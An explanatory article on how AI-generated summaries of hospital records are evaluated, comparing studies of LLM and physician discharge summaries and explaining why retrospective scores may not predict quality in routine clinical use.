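# Do retrospective evaluations of clinical AI summaries hold in routine use?

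## How AI summaries of patient records are made and tested

Hospitals keep patient information in an electronic health record (EHR), a digital file of notes, test results, orders and letters. In *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements*, Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026) put the share of US hospitals with an EHR at 99%. Staff add to the record every shift, and someone eventually has to summarize it for the next nurse or the family doctor. Large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in response to written instructions, can now produce such a summary directly from the record. Before releasing such a tool, a hospital usually tests it by having physicians read and rate summaries of past patients' records.

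### One stay in hospital

Ruth Hall, an invented patient, is 71 and has high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat. On Monday evening she comes to the emergency department with a fever and a cough. A nurse enters her temperature and oxygen level in the EHR, the emergency doctor writes a note, and an X-ray report showing pneumonia follows within the hour. The doctor who admits her to a ward writes a longer note with her history and medicines, including lisinopril, a blood-pressure tablet.

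After that, nurses add measurements to the record through each shift, and a ward doctor writes a progress note every day. On Tuesday Mrs Hall's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has risen from 0.9 to 2.1 milligrams per decilitre, and the doctor stops the lisinopril. On Wednesday she still has a fever, so the team orders a CT scan. The radiologist reports the pneumonia and a 9-millimetre nodule in the other lung, and advises a repeat scan in three months. A different doctor takes over on Thursday. By Friday her creatinine is down to 1.2 and she can go home, with antibiotic tablets and instructions not to take lisinopril until her family doctor has checked her kidneys again.

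When a patient leaves the hospital, a doctor has to write a discharge summary. Templates in the electronic health record fill in some of it, such as test results and the medication list. Writing the hospital course, the narrative of what happened during the stay, is laborious, especially for a doctor who met the patient only the day before and must piece together the earlier days from a colleague's notes. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) cites a report in which 44% of hospital physicians described themselves as too busy to prepare good summaries.

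A drafting tool gathers the notes from the stay, joins them into one text and sends it to the model with an instruction to write the narrative. In their discharge study, Williams and colleagues supplied all the notes from each stay except those about the discharge itself. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or fragments of words) at once, and the team left out any stay whose notes exceeded 31,000 tokens. The choice of input matters. If the tool sends doctors' notes but not scan reports, Mrs Hall's nodule reaches the model only if a doctor mentioned it in a progress note.

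Suppose the model returns this draft:

> Mrs Hall, 71, came to the emergency department with fever and cough from pneumonia and improved on intravenous antibiotics. Her creatinine rose to 1.2 on the second day, and the team stopped lisinopril. She went home on Friday with antibiotic tablets. She will see a cardiologist in two weeks.

The doctor checks the draft against memory and as much of the record as time allows, changes what looks wrong, and signs it. The signed summary then goes to readers who, apart from Mrs Hall herself, were not present during her hospital stay. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) lists the readers of such summaries as primary care physicians, clinicians in nursing facilities, consulting physicians and, increasingly, patients.

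### Errors and ratings

The draft reads well but has three errors. Leaving out the nodule is an omission, because the nodule is clinically relevant and in the record. The creatinine figure is an inaccuracy, because it contradicts the record (1.2 was Friday's value, not Tuesday's). The cardiology appointment is a hallucination, because it has no basis in the record; nobody booked one or wrote about booking one. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) call an error an inaccuracy if the correct value is somewhere in the notes, and a hallucination if there is no correct value to find.

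Omissions are harder to count than false statements. A reviewer can check a false statement against the record, but to identify an omission they must decide what the summary should have included, and hospital physicians and family doctors differ on how much detail a discharge narrative needs. Some measures ignore omissions. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) monitor summaries from ChatEHR, a system Stanford built for its own hospitals, by counting unsupported claims, meaning hallucinations plus inaccuracies. Such a count would include the errors about Mrs Hall's cardiologist and creatinine but not the missing nodule, the error most likely to hurt her.

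Reviewers often rate a whole summary from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). In the discharge study, they separately scored overall quality, comprehensiveness, concision and coherence, without knowing whether a physician or the model had written the text. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital scored completeness, correctness and conciseness in much the same way. These scores are quick to give and easy to average, but they can be too high. A reviewer who likes a short, clear text and has not noticed the nodule could well give Mrs Hall's draft a 4. As Subramanian and Rosner point out, there has been no standard framework for such ratings, so health systems have had to devise their own, though validated instruments have begun to appear.

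A harm rating is a judgement of how badly an error could hurt the patient and how likely that is. Both teams led by Williams adapted a scale from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body. It runs from 0 (no potential for harm) through 1 (distress or inconvenience), 2 (additional treatment), 3 (temporary harm) and 4 (permanent harm) up to 7 (death). The cardiology appointment might get a 1, for some confusion and a wasted phone call. The nodule is harder to rate because most such nodules are harmless but some are early cancers. The reviewer must somehow combine severity and likelihood in one number, so two sensible physicians could easily differ by three points.

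Inter-rater agreement measures how far independent reviewers give the same summary the same rating, beyond what chance would produce. If two reviewers each flagged 10 of 100 summaries for a hallucination at random, they would still agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 gives 81% where neither flags anything and 0.1 × 0.1 gives another 1% where both do. If they actually agree on 90, they have covered (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44, of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, which is much weaker agreement than 90% suggests. In the emergency study, Williams and colleagues report agreement rates of 91.9% to 95.8% before reviewers settled their differences, without correcting for chance. The Dutch team used Gwet's AC2, a statistic that does correct for chance.

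### Chart summaries and open chat

Hospital-course drafting has a natural checkpoint in the signature. Other tools have a weaker one, or none.

A chart summary condenses a patient's record for a clinician to read before a visit or a shift. In a 2024 pilot at Stanford, software summarized a year of notes for three physicians in an ear, nose and throat clinic, putting the patient's symptoms, medications, scan results and reason for referral in one place. In another pilot, software drafted a shift summary for nurses from the measurements and medicines charted during the shift.

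Open chat lets clinicians ask any question about a patient's record. In ChatEHR, the user chooses which parts of the record to load and for what period, then types a question, such as why a colleague stopped lisinopril. Stanford opened the chat to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025 and asked them to watch a training video that stressed checking the output before relying on it for decisions. Users most often asked for summaries.

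Some of these tools are easier to test before use than others. Hospital-course drafts and chart summaries are each generated from a fixed instruction, so testers can compare the output with expert answers for past cases. But testers can't know in advance what users will ask in chat. Shah and colleagues concluded that no set of benchmarks could anticipate every use, and they sort the chat logs afterwards to find out what people asked for and how often the answers were wrong.

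### From past records to daily care

A tool can pass through four stages of testing, though hospitals do not always use all of them.

Retrospective evaluation uses the records of past patients and has no effect on their care. For the discharge study, Williams and colleagues randomly selected 100 of the 6,189 stays that met their criteria. To qualify, a stay had to last three to six days, remain under one specialty, and end with the patient discharged alive. Mrs Hall's stay would have qualified if her notes were short enough, but a three-week stay that included intensive care would not. The records in a retrospective evaluation are also complete, including any notes and results that were added late.

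Old records can also make a tool look worse, because software has often removed names and other identifying details from the notes researchers use. In the emergency study, the most common type of hallucination was a guess at removed text (15 instances). One guess changed a migraine to vertigo from a likely stroke, and scored 6 for potential harm. A live record would still contain the removed text, so the model would not have had to guess it.

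In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients' records, but the hospital hides its output from the clinicians treating them. The tool uses a live data feed, and the records are still unfinished. A patient's last progress note may be missing, or the CT report may be in a part of the EHR that the software does not query. Reviewers can compare the hidden draft with what the doctor writes unaided, but they cannot learn what the doctor would have done with the draft.

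A prospective pilot is a limited, time-bound trial in live care. Stanford's clinic pilot lasted six weeks and covered 29 patients; its chat pilot began with 15 users in January 2025 and had more than 150 by June. In a pilot, clinicians may catch the model's errors before they reach the patient, or may accept them without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. Pilots also get unusual attention. The Stanford team ran surveys, interviews and a daily support channel, and changed the software as complaints came in. Users under those conditions probably didn't behave exactly like the thousands who came later.

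Post-deployment monitoring means measuring quality repeatedly during routine use, which has no end date, where nobody picks the cases and the model may change when a supplier updates or withdraws it. The team at Stanford reruns its test cases for each fixed task when the underlying model changes, and estimated the rate of unsupported claims in chat summaries from a 10% sample of sessions. User ratings are scarce. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 1,196 (1.6%) of 74,729 interactions with an LLM system inside the EHR of an academic medical center. Nurses rated far more readily than resident physicians did, so the ratings do not represent users evenly.

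### How widely hospitals use the tools

Many US hospitals already use AI to summarise patient records. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed responses from 2,203 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey, weighted to represent the country. They found that 34% of hospitals used AI to generate discharge summaries, 33% to summarise charts for nursing handoff and 26% to summarise charts when a patient arrives from another care setting. About 77% used some form of generative AI.

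*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI tools built into the EHR in 2024. The 2025 figure for built-in tools alone is 61%, so their use roughly doubled in a year. The survey does not measure how many summaries are produced, and a hospital may answer yes even if only one ward uses the tools. Epic, the largest vendor, whose record system more than half of the surveyed hospitals use, announced in February 2026 that clinicians were using its chart-summary feature over 16 million times a month, nearly three times the figure for November 2025.

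Most studies of LLMs in health care have not used real patient data. In a 2025 systematic review of 519 studies, cited by Unell and colleagues, only 5% did; the others relied on material such as exam questions and made-up cases. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger review, identified 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

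A hospital that wants to know how good its AI summaries are will mostly find studies of past records, if it finds studies of real patients at all. The question is whether good results on those records still hold when the tool runs every day, on whichever patients come in, and clinicians have little time to check the summaries.

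## Retrospective comparisons of AI and physician summaries

A clinician normally writes and signs a discharge summary when a hospital stay ends, so researchers can compare a model's summaries with existing ones. Physicians rate both without knowing which is which. Both sets of summaries describe the same kind of patient, so a clear difference in the ratings should come from the writing.

Early comparisons used short texts. Stanford HAI's *AI can outperform humans writing medical summaries* describes how Chaudhari, Van Veen and colleagues adapted eight language models to summarise radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and doctor-patient conversations. Ten physicians then compared the best results with summaries by medical experts. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models matched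 or beat the experts in 81% of cases. Summarising a hospital stay is harder because the model has to combine many notes by different people, some of which repeat or contradict one another.

### Overall quality

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Williams and colleagues compared narratives by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with physicians' narratives for the 100 short stays described earlier. The reviewers were 22 senior physicians, of whom 14 worked in the hospital and eight in primary care or nursing facilities, which receive such summaries. They rated the overall quality of the model's narratives at an average of 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' at 3.77, and showed no clear preference for either. They rated the model's narratives more concise (4.01 against 3.70) and slightly more coherent (4.16 against 4.01), but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13).

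The gap in overall quality was not statistically significant, but a small study can miss a real difference. A rough calculation from the averages and their spread suggests that the model could be anywhere from about a quarter of a point worse to very slightly better. A quarter of a point is small on a five-point scale, so Williams and colleagues' description of the two as "comparable" seems fair for stays like these.

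A much larger study, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026), had results clearly in the model's favour. According to Imperial College London, whose researchers ran the study, the team took 1,294 real hospital stays, had GPT-4o-mini (a smaller OpenAI model) summarise half of them, and kept the clinicians' original summaries for the other half. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged the texts blind. They would have signed 92% of the AI summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

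Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, puts the gap at 22.2 percentage points. The team had planned a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the AI text is worse by more than a preset margin, and the AI summaries passed easily. Ratings for accuracy, completeness, tone and clarity favoured the model by 19 to 29 points. The summaries covered stays at five hospitals between September 2022 and September 2023, and half of the stays lasted three days or less.

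Reviewers at UCSF read both summaries of each stay, whereas the London doctors saw only one. Reading both makes omissions easier to spot, because a reviewer can notice that a detail in one summary is missing from the other. The London doctors' task was closer to that of a doctor about to sign a summary. The London design needs the two groups of patients to be similar, but with about 650 stays in each group, a chance difference between them is very unlikely to explain a 22-point gap.

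Some of the same researchers had earlier developed the method on a much smaller scale. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), junior doctors picked 52 of their own past patients, used 43 of the cases to improve the instructions to GPT-4, and held back nine for a final test. They would have signed eight of the nine summaries, five of those only after minor changes. Nine cases are too few to settle much, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of summaries doctors would refuse to sign runs from 2% to 43%. The study also had no physician-written summaries for comparison. The researchers called for a larger evaluation.

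The most lopsided result comes from Stony Brook University in New York. *Study*, a Newsday report (Spangler, 2026), describes a comparison of AI and physician summaries for 60 cases. Physician reviewers preferred the AI version 95% of the time and found it easier to understand, explain to patients and use for follow-up care. The researchers used GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and concentrated on longer stays, which UCSF left out. Rachel Wong, one of the study's authors, told Spangler that going through weeks or months of reports could take a doctor hours.

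The results are mixed, however. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the Dutch comparison of 292 pairs, reported equal total scores, but reviewers found the AI text less complete and trusted it less often.

### Errors and harm

An overall score can hide a good deal, so the UCSF team also had reviewers search each narrative for errors. Two hospital physicians independently checked both narratives against all the notes from the stay, and a third person merged the duplicates. The physicians' narratives came out better:

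| Average per narrative | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Omissions account for most of the gap between the model's summaries and the physicians'. The model hallucinated no more than the physicians did.

The average error was about equally harmful in both sets of texts, scoring 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the physicians on the scale from 0 to 7, but the model made more errors. Multiplying the number of errors by their average harm gives about 3.9 points per narrative for the model and 2.4 for the physicians. This total is a crude measure, because two errors that cause inconvenience are not equivalent to one that leads to extra treatment. But reviewers also rated the model's narratives as more harmful overall, with an average of 0.84 against 0.36 for the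 physicians'. Both averages are below 1, the score for distress or inconvenience.

Low average scores are only partly reassuring, because the harm to patients comes from rare, serious errors. Reviewers gave a score of 4 or more, meaning potential for permanent harm, to six errors in the model's narratives and five in the physicians'. Ten of these 11 errors were omissions, like Mrs Hall's missing lung nodule. A hundred stays are far too few to tell whether the model makes such errors more often than physicians do.

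In London, the AI summaries had lower harm ratings than the clinicians' summaries. Each summary included an account of the stay and a plan for what should happen next. Yesil reports potential harm scores of 3 or higher for 26.2% of the AI accounts and 45.1% of the clinicians' accounts, and for 26.8% of the AI plans and 51.5% of the clinicians' plans.

Those numbers are surprisingly high for documents that hospitals had already been using, and much higher than UCSF's. Physicians' narratives at UCSF averaged 0.36, so at most 12% of them could have scored 3 or higher, and only if all the rest scored 0. London's clinicians may have written far more dangerous summaries, but it seems likelier that the raters used a different scale or applied it more strictly. Either way, the London figure of 26% isn't a reliable estimate of the rate of dangerous AI drafts a hospital would see. The gap between AI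 and clinicians in the same study is more informative, because the same raters applied the same scale to both.

At Stony Brook, reviewers found fewer clinically relevant omissions in the AI text, the reverse of the UCSF result. They found no significant difference in how severe or likely any harm would be, so a 95% preference does not imply a safer summary, although a study of sixty cases could easily miss a difference in harm.

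An error count is hard to interpret without a physician's summary for comparison. In the emergency study, Williams, Bains and colleagues had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo summarise 100 emergency visits at UCSF. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries had no errors; 42% contained a hallucination, 47% omitted something clinically relevant, and 10% contained an inaccuracy.

According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, a preprint of the study, GPT-4 only had to cut a clinician's note of about 800 words to about 235. Some of the hallucinations were the guesses at removed text mentioned earlier. The researchers did not have physicians summarise the same notes, so we don't know how many physician summaries would have been free of errors. Physicians in the discharge study averaged nearly two errors per narrative, which suggests that many would have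 contained errors.

In the study, hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan, which tells the next clinician what to do. Omissions were concentrated in the patient's history and physical examination findings. The average harm score was only 0.57, but three errors scored 4 or more. A doctor with a minute to check a draft could reasonably start with the plan, though that wouldn't help with a finding missing from the history.

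### The physicians' own summaries

A model can compare well with physicians because its summaries are good or because theirs are poor. The London raters would have declined to sign 30% of the clinicians' summaries, which were the originals from real hospital stays. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research showing that conventional discharge reports are often incomplete, late or missing a usable plan.

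Physicians also make factual mistakes. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* reports that four of ten physicians' summaries gave the wrong number of days since the operation at least once. The sampled AI summaries had no such error. An automated check of 4,538 physicians' summaries flagged only 6%, so either the first ten had unusually many errors by chance or the automated check missed many.

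Differences in the physicians' text could explain part of the gap between London and UCSF. At the London hospitals, doctors in their first two years after medical school routinely write discharge summaries, and they may write them less well than the physicians whose work UCSF used. The London comparison is still fair, because a hospital deciding whether to use a tool would otherwise rely on what its own doctors write under ordinary working conditions. But a hospital whose doctors write better summaries should expect a smaller advantage, or none.

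Physicians have one disadvantage in these studies that is unrelated to how well they write. Golchini and colleagues tested one-line summaries, which open an emergency physician's note by stating who the patient is, the relevant history, and why they have come. For 99 emergency visits at UCSF, GPT-4o wrote this summary from notes on the patient's previous hospital admission and the complaint recorded at triage. Emergency physicians rated it alongside the treating physician's summary, without knowing who had written each.

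The model scored higher than the physicians on all three scales: 4.18 versus 3.40 for accuracy, 3.69 versus 3.25 for completeness, and 3.88 versus 3.21 for usefulness in clinical work.

But the reviewers checked both sentences against the notes available to the model, while the treating physician had also talked to the patient. If a patient mentions that she stopped her blood thinner last week and the physician includes this, a reviewer who finds no trace of it in the old notes may mark it as an invention, even though it is true and could be the most important detail. The team excluded 12 of 111 evaluations because the physician's sentence gave a different complaint from the one supplied to the model, but they still regard their results as a likely upper limit on the model's real advantage.

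The same problem could affect discharge summaries. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" at UCSF may be things they knew but had never written down. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues cite earlier work by Ando and colleagues, who traced 39% of the information in discharge summaries to sources outside the inpatient record, and up to 11% to the doctor's memory. A model can't include this information unless someone provides it. Reviewers who have only the notes can't see that it is missing, so the omission doesn't lower the model's ratings. For three of the nine test cases in the London development study, the doctors said they would have needed to consult the treating team because the notes did not contain enough information.

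### The question reviewers answer

The development study also shows that results can depend heavily on the answers a form allows. The team asked doctors about each summary, "would you be willing to sign your name to it?" In the first round, doctors could answer only yes or no, and they said no to 47% of the summaries. In the second round, the team added the option "yes, with minor changes", and refusals fell to 18%.

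The researchers had changed the instructions and removed unhelpful notes between rounds, but the share of plain yeses barely moved, from 53% to 54%. Most of the apparent improvement could come from doctors who would have said no in the first round choosing the new middle answer. That answer is sensible, since doctors can edit a draft before they sign it, but it means a high approval rate can include many texts with something wrong in them.

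In the main London results, doctors would have refused 8% of the AI summaries, yet 26.2% had a harm score of 3 or higher for the account of the stay. Even if every refused summary was among the harmful ones, at least 18% of the AI summaries had both a high harm score and a doctor's provisional approval. The doctors presumably meant to correct these summaries before signing, so the 92% provisional approval rate depends on edits that nobody in the study had to make.

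GPT-4o's one-line summaries scored 0.78 points higher than the physicians' for accuracy, but reviewers did not clearly prefer them. They chose GPT-4o's summary in 50 of the 99 cases, the physician's in 38, and neither in 11. Excluding ties, reviewers chose GPT-4o's 56.8% of the time, with a confidence interval from 46.4% to 66.7%, so the result is compatible with an even split.

The reviewers' comments give some idea why. One preferred a physician's sentence that mentioned unstable vital signs because it "would prompt me to see the patient sooner." Others chose the physician's version for a detail that changed what they thought might be wrong with the patient. A reviewer may prefer a sentence with one such detail to a sentence that is more accurate on average, which seems reasonable in an emergency department.

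### Notes, instructions and models

The prompt (the instructions given to the model) and the choice of notes also affect the result. Before writing their prompt, the London developers watched junior doctors prepare discharge summaries and recorded which documents the doctors opened. After the first round, they dropped most nursing notes and other material that the doctors thought less useful, and added examples of good summaries. They also had to reconfigure a safety filter that had been blocking notes containing language it classed as violent.

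Golchini and colleagues first prompted a model to write one-line summaries without giving it examples, and it repeatedly presented old events as new. It described long-standing conditions as the reason for the visit, and test results from an earlier admission as current. Either mistake could badly mislead a doctor, for instance by making an old normal result look like today's. The team then used software to find the three most similar past cases and added the physicians' one-line summaries of those cases to the prompt. This made such errors much rarer but did not eliminate them.

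Golchini and colleagues attribute their model's larger lead, compared with the one Williams and colleagues found, to this method and to letting the model choose which notes to read. They may be right, but their study can't show it, because they also used a newer model on a different task and reviewers never rated a version without the examples.

Larger models aren't always better. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, researchers at a Swiss hospital found that a smaller model with extra training on the task wrote better German discharge notes than larger models given only a prompt. Simpler cases also got higher ratings, regardless of method.

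Newer models seem to write better summaries, although only one of these comparisons isolates the effect of the model. On the same 100 emergency visits, 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, compared with 10% of GPT-3.5-turbo's. In comparisons between studies, the hospital, patients, prompt and raters change along with the model. GPT-4 Turbo tied with physicians at UCSF, and raters at Stony Brook had a 95% preference for GPT-5.2. These results are consistent with steady improvement, but Stony Brook also chose longer stays, which physicians may summarize less well. GPT-4o-mini also did very well in London, although OpenAI built it to be small and cheap.

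OpenAI has since superseded all the models in these studies: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The older error rates are therefore poor estimates of what a hospital would get today, and are probably too high. Better models may omit less of what is in the notes, but their summaries still can't include conversations that no one wrote down, so the older rates shouldn't simply be adjusted downward.

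### What a comparison of finished texts leaves out

For the question of who writes the better summary from a given set of notes, blinded comparison is a good design. It gives the model and the physicians the same kind of case, keeps opinions about AI mostly out of the ratings, and exposes the faults of current practice. (Blinding is never perfect. Golchini and colleagues gave their model a list of medical abbreviations, partly because writing terms out in full could have given it away.)

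Hospitals mostly need to know how good a model's summary is after a doctor has edited it, but these comparisons set the model's unedited draft against the physician's final version. The edited summary could be better or worse than either text. A doctor who adds what the model missed would combine their own knowledge with the model's concision. If the doctor only skims the draft before signing, the omissions stay, and so may a few errors the doctor would never have made alone. The ratings above can't show which of these would happen, because no reviewer was editing a summary for a patient about to go home.

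Reviewers also work under easier conditions than ward doctors. In the London development study, they spent about ten minutes on each case, with the relevant notes already collected. A ward doctor may have less time and may need the draft before the last results are in. Wong expects the tools to save doctors time, but ratings of finished texts can't measure that. The harm scores don't measure actual harm either, because no one followed the patients.

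A retrospective comparison also tests one model, with one prompt, on records from one period. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues warn that suppliers change their models and that hospitals' own data change too, so a hospital would need to track versions and keep measuring performance. Imperial's researchers now plan to study whether family doctors find the AI summaries useful, and to develop ways of auditing them. Many US hospitals have already adopted such tools, although Fusheng Wang, who co-wrote the Stony Brook study, told Spangler that hospitals would probably run pilots and do more research before adopting them widely.

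## Why a retrospective score may not predict live quality

Suppose reviewers find 95% of the drafts a tool writes from old records acceptable, and the hospital then starts using it. The share in live use may well differ, even if the test was sound. Different kinds of patients come in, some notes have not arrived when the tool writes the draft, and the supplier may replace the model. Different people also judge the drafts, which can change the score even for identical text.

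Researchers have observed some of these causes in live AI summaries. For others, there is only evidence from related tasks, such as diagnosis, or a plausible argument.

### Different patients

Case mix, the make-up of the patients a tool serves, affects the score through simple arithmetic. Live quality is the sum, over patient groups, of each group's share of live use times the quality in that group:

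Q = Σ w(g) × q(g)

Here w(g) is the share of group g in live use, and q(g) is the quality of the drafts for that group. Imagine a tool whose drafts are acceptable for 95% of short stays and 75% of long ones:

| | Short stays | Long stays | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test set of short stays only | 95% | not tested | 95% |
| Live use, 30% long stays | 95% | 75% | 89% |
| The same, with late notes missing | 90% | 75% | 85.5% |

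The 89% is the weighted average for 70% short stays, at 95% quality, and 30% longer stays, at 75% (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 75). In the last row, some notes also arrive too late for the draft, which lowers quality to 90% for short stays and 85.5% overall. Case mix accounts for six points of the total 9.5-point drop and late notes for the other 3.5, so a faster data feed would recover only those 3.5 points.

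The average also doesn't show that the bad drafts are concentrated in long stays. When 89% of drafts are acceptable, 11 in every 100 are not, and about two-thirds of those (7.5) are for long-stay patients, who make up less than a third of all patients.

Test sets include only selected patients. Williams and colleagues found 6,189 eligible stays in a database of 145,501 hospital-medicine stays, or about 4%, although some of the rest probably fell outside the study's years. An experiment by Small and colleagues, which Subramanian and Rosner discuss, used stays of four to eight days. Golchini and colleagues kept 3,984 of 10,631 emergency visits because they wanted patients with a previous admission and complete notes.

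It is less clear that drafts get worse as stays get longer. In *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT for the Summarization of Patient Medical Histories*, a pilot on patients with lung disease, resident physicians wrote significantly better summaries than the AI overall, but not for stays of 90 days or more. The model may have summarized long stays well, the residents may have summarized them badly, or the pilot may have had too few such patients to show a difference. Golchini and colleagues found almost no correlation between the total length of the notes and the model's ratings, but their notes averaged about 5,600 words per patient, far fewer than a month in intensive care would produce.

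The 75% in the example is a guess, and a hospital would have to measure its own figure. The bias can also make a tool look worse than it is, as it would have if the test had included only long stays and produced a score of 75%.

For *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the clinical team chose cases to cover a range of specialties, lengths of stay and levels of complexity. Such a set shows how a tool handles different patients, but its average score doesn't estimate live quality because the groups don't appear in their usual proportions. To estimate that, a hospital can get the proportions from its admissions data, but it also needs enough rated drafts in each group.

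### Notes that arrive late

A retrospective test can give a model information that it would not yet have in live use. If the software drafts a patient's summary at 5 a.m., it may miss what happens later that morning. Her last creatinine result might come back at 8, and at 10 the doctor might decide that she should stay off lisinopril until her family doctor has checked her kidneys. A retrospective test would give the model her finished record, which includes both facts. The live model has neither, so its draft omits them however well it writes.

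In live use, AI summaries have missed events that happened after they were written. MedAgentBrief, a Stanford tool, drafts hospital courses for patients still on the ward. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, physicians on one unit received the drafts by secure email every morning. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that many of the items missing from the drafts were events that happened after the software wrote the drafts overnight. It is unclear how many omissions late information causes in live summaries overall.

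*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference between live and finished data for an older kind of model, one that predicts which patients at University of Michigan Health will catch a gut infection, *Clostridioides difficile*, in hospital. The team had developed the model on a research database that new data took between a day and a week to reach. For live predictions, they built a second feed with a delay of less than eight hours.

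The team scored the model by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who gets the infection above a random patient who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.778 on one year's finished data and 0.767 live in the following year. The team later extracted the live year's data again from the research database, and the model scored 0.783. With finished data, the model did slightly better in the new year than in the old one, and using the live feed lowered its score by 0.016.

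That loss was small and not statistically significant, but 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed at least once between the two feeds. Replacing the live medication histories with the finished ones raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study. Such discrepancies could do more harm to a summary that lists a patient's medicines than to a risk score, because a reader acts on each line of the summary.

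The same design would work for summaries. A hospital could keep the live drafts, run the same model with the same instructions on the finished records a week later, and have reviewers rate both sets.

Hindsight can also enter through the wording of a note, when someone who already knows the diagnosis mentions the symptoms that fit it and leaves out the rest. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four language models different texts about the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked for the diagnosis. The models were right 25.4% of the time with the triage record and earlier medical history, 39.7% with an AI-written case summary of the sort that benchmarks use, and 45.3% with the history section of the discharge summary. Deleting disease names from all the texts left the gaps about as wide.

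Zhu and colleagues call these gaps an upper bound. Their database has no record of what patients told the doctor on arrival, so some of the extra information may have been available from the start. The gaps can also change with the wording of the instructions. When the team reworded them for one model, its gap between the discharge history and the arrival record shrank from 20.7 points to 7.1.

A retrospective test can give the model text from later in the stay, which the doctor on duty would not yet have had when the summary was needed. This matters more for admission and shift-handover summaries than for discharge summaries. By discharge, the treating doctor usually knows the diagnosis, and Williams and colleagues removed the discharge notes from the model's input. No one appears to have measured this effect for summaries.

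### Records the software only partly reads

A model can also miss information that has been in the record for days. *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract on the pilot, reports that the system takes signed physician notes as its input. Some of the omissions epocrates describes were laboratory and pathology results stored outside those notes. Unsigned physician notes would presumably be missing too.

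Other tools use retrieval, in which software searches the record and passes only the documents it finds to the model. The search often depends on labels such as date, author and document type. If Mrs Hall's CT report is labelled with the wrong date, a search for documents from this week's stay misses it, and the model never receives the report of the nodule.

*Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a retrieval system that hospital staff can set up to pull specific facts from records. At the hospital where it ran, many documents lacked the dates of the stay, the author or links to related documents, and some timestamps were wrong. The paper suggests that hospitals built their data systems for billing, so they never needed this information to be complete. Researchers can sort out which notes belong to which stay when they prepare a test set, so a retrospective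 test may never expose these problems.

Reading only part of the record isn't always harmful. Golchini and colleagues let their model choose among up to seven notes per patient, and it read 53% of them. Ratings averaged 4.05 when it read an available imaging report and 3.58 when it skipped one, but that difference could be due to chance. Longer progress notes were associated with slightly less complete summaries, so skipping some may have helped. The reviewers had all the notes, so they could lower a summary's rating for leaving out information from notes the model had skipped. Reviewers given only the notes the model had read would miss those omissions.

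### Wording and updates

In open chat, the quality of a summary can depend on how the doctor words the request, which makes little difference in a tool with a fixed instruction. One doctor may ask for "a summary of the stay" and another may type "kidneys?", and neither request specifies how much detail the model should give. Testers tend to write clear, complete questions, so their scores may not predict how well the model handles vaguer ones.

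When Zhu and colleagues reworded a model's instructions, its correct diagnoses from the same discharge histories fell from 45.1% to 26.2%. The model was a fairly small one from 2024, and it was choosing among 50 diagnoses rather than summarising. Users' wording could plausibly also make chart summaries in chat worse, but that effect is undocumented.

Fixed instructions and the model behind them can also change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the title phrase for changes that materially affect how an AI system behaves but that its provider does not disclose. A provider can alter the model, the hidden instructions, the way the system retrieves documents, or the rules that decide which model answers which request, all without changing the name customers see.

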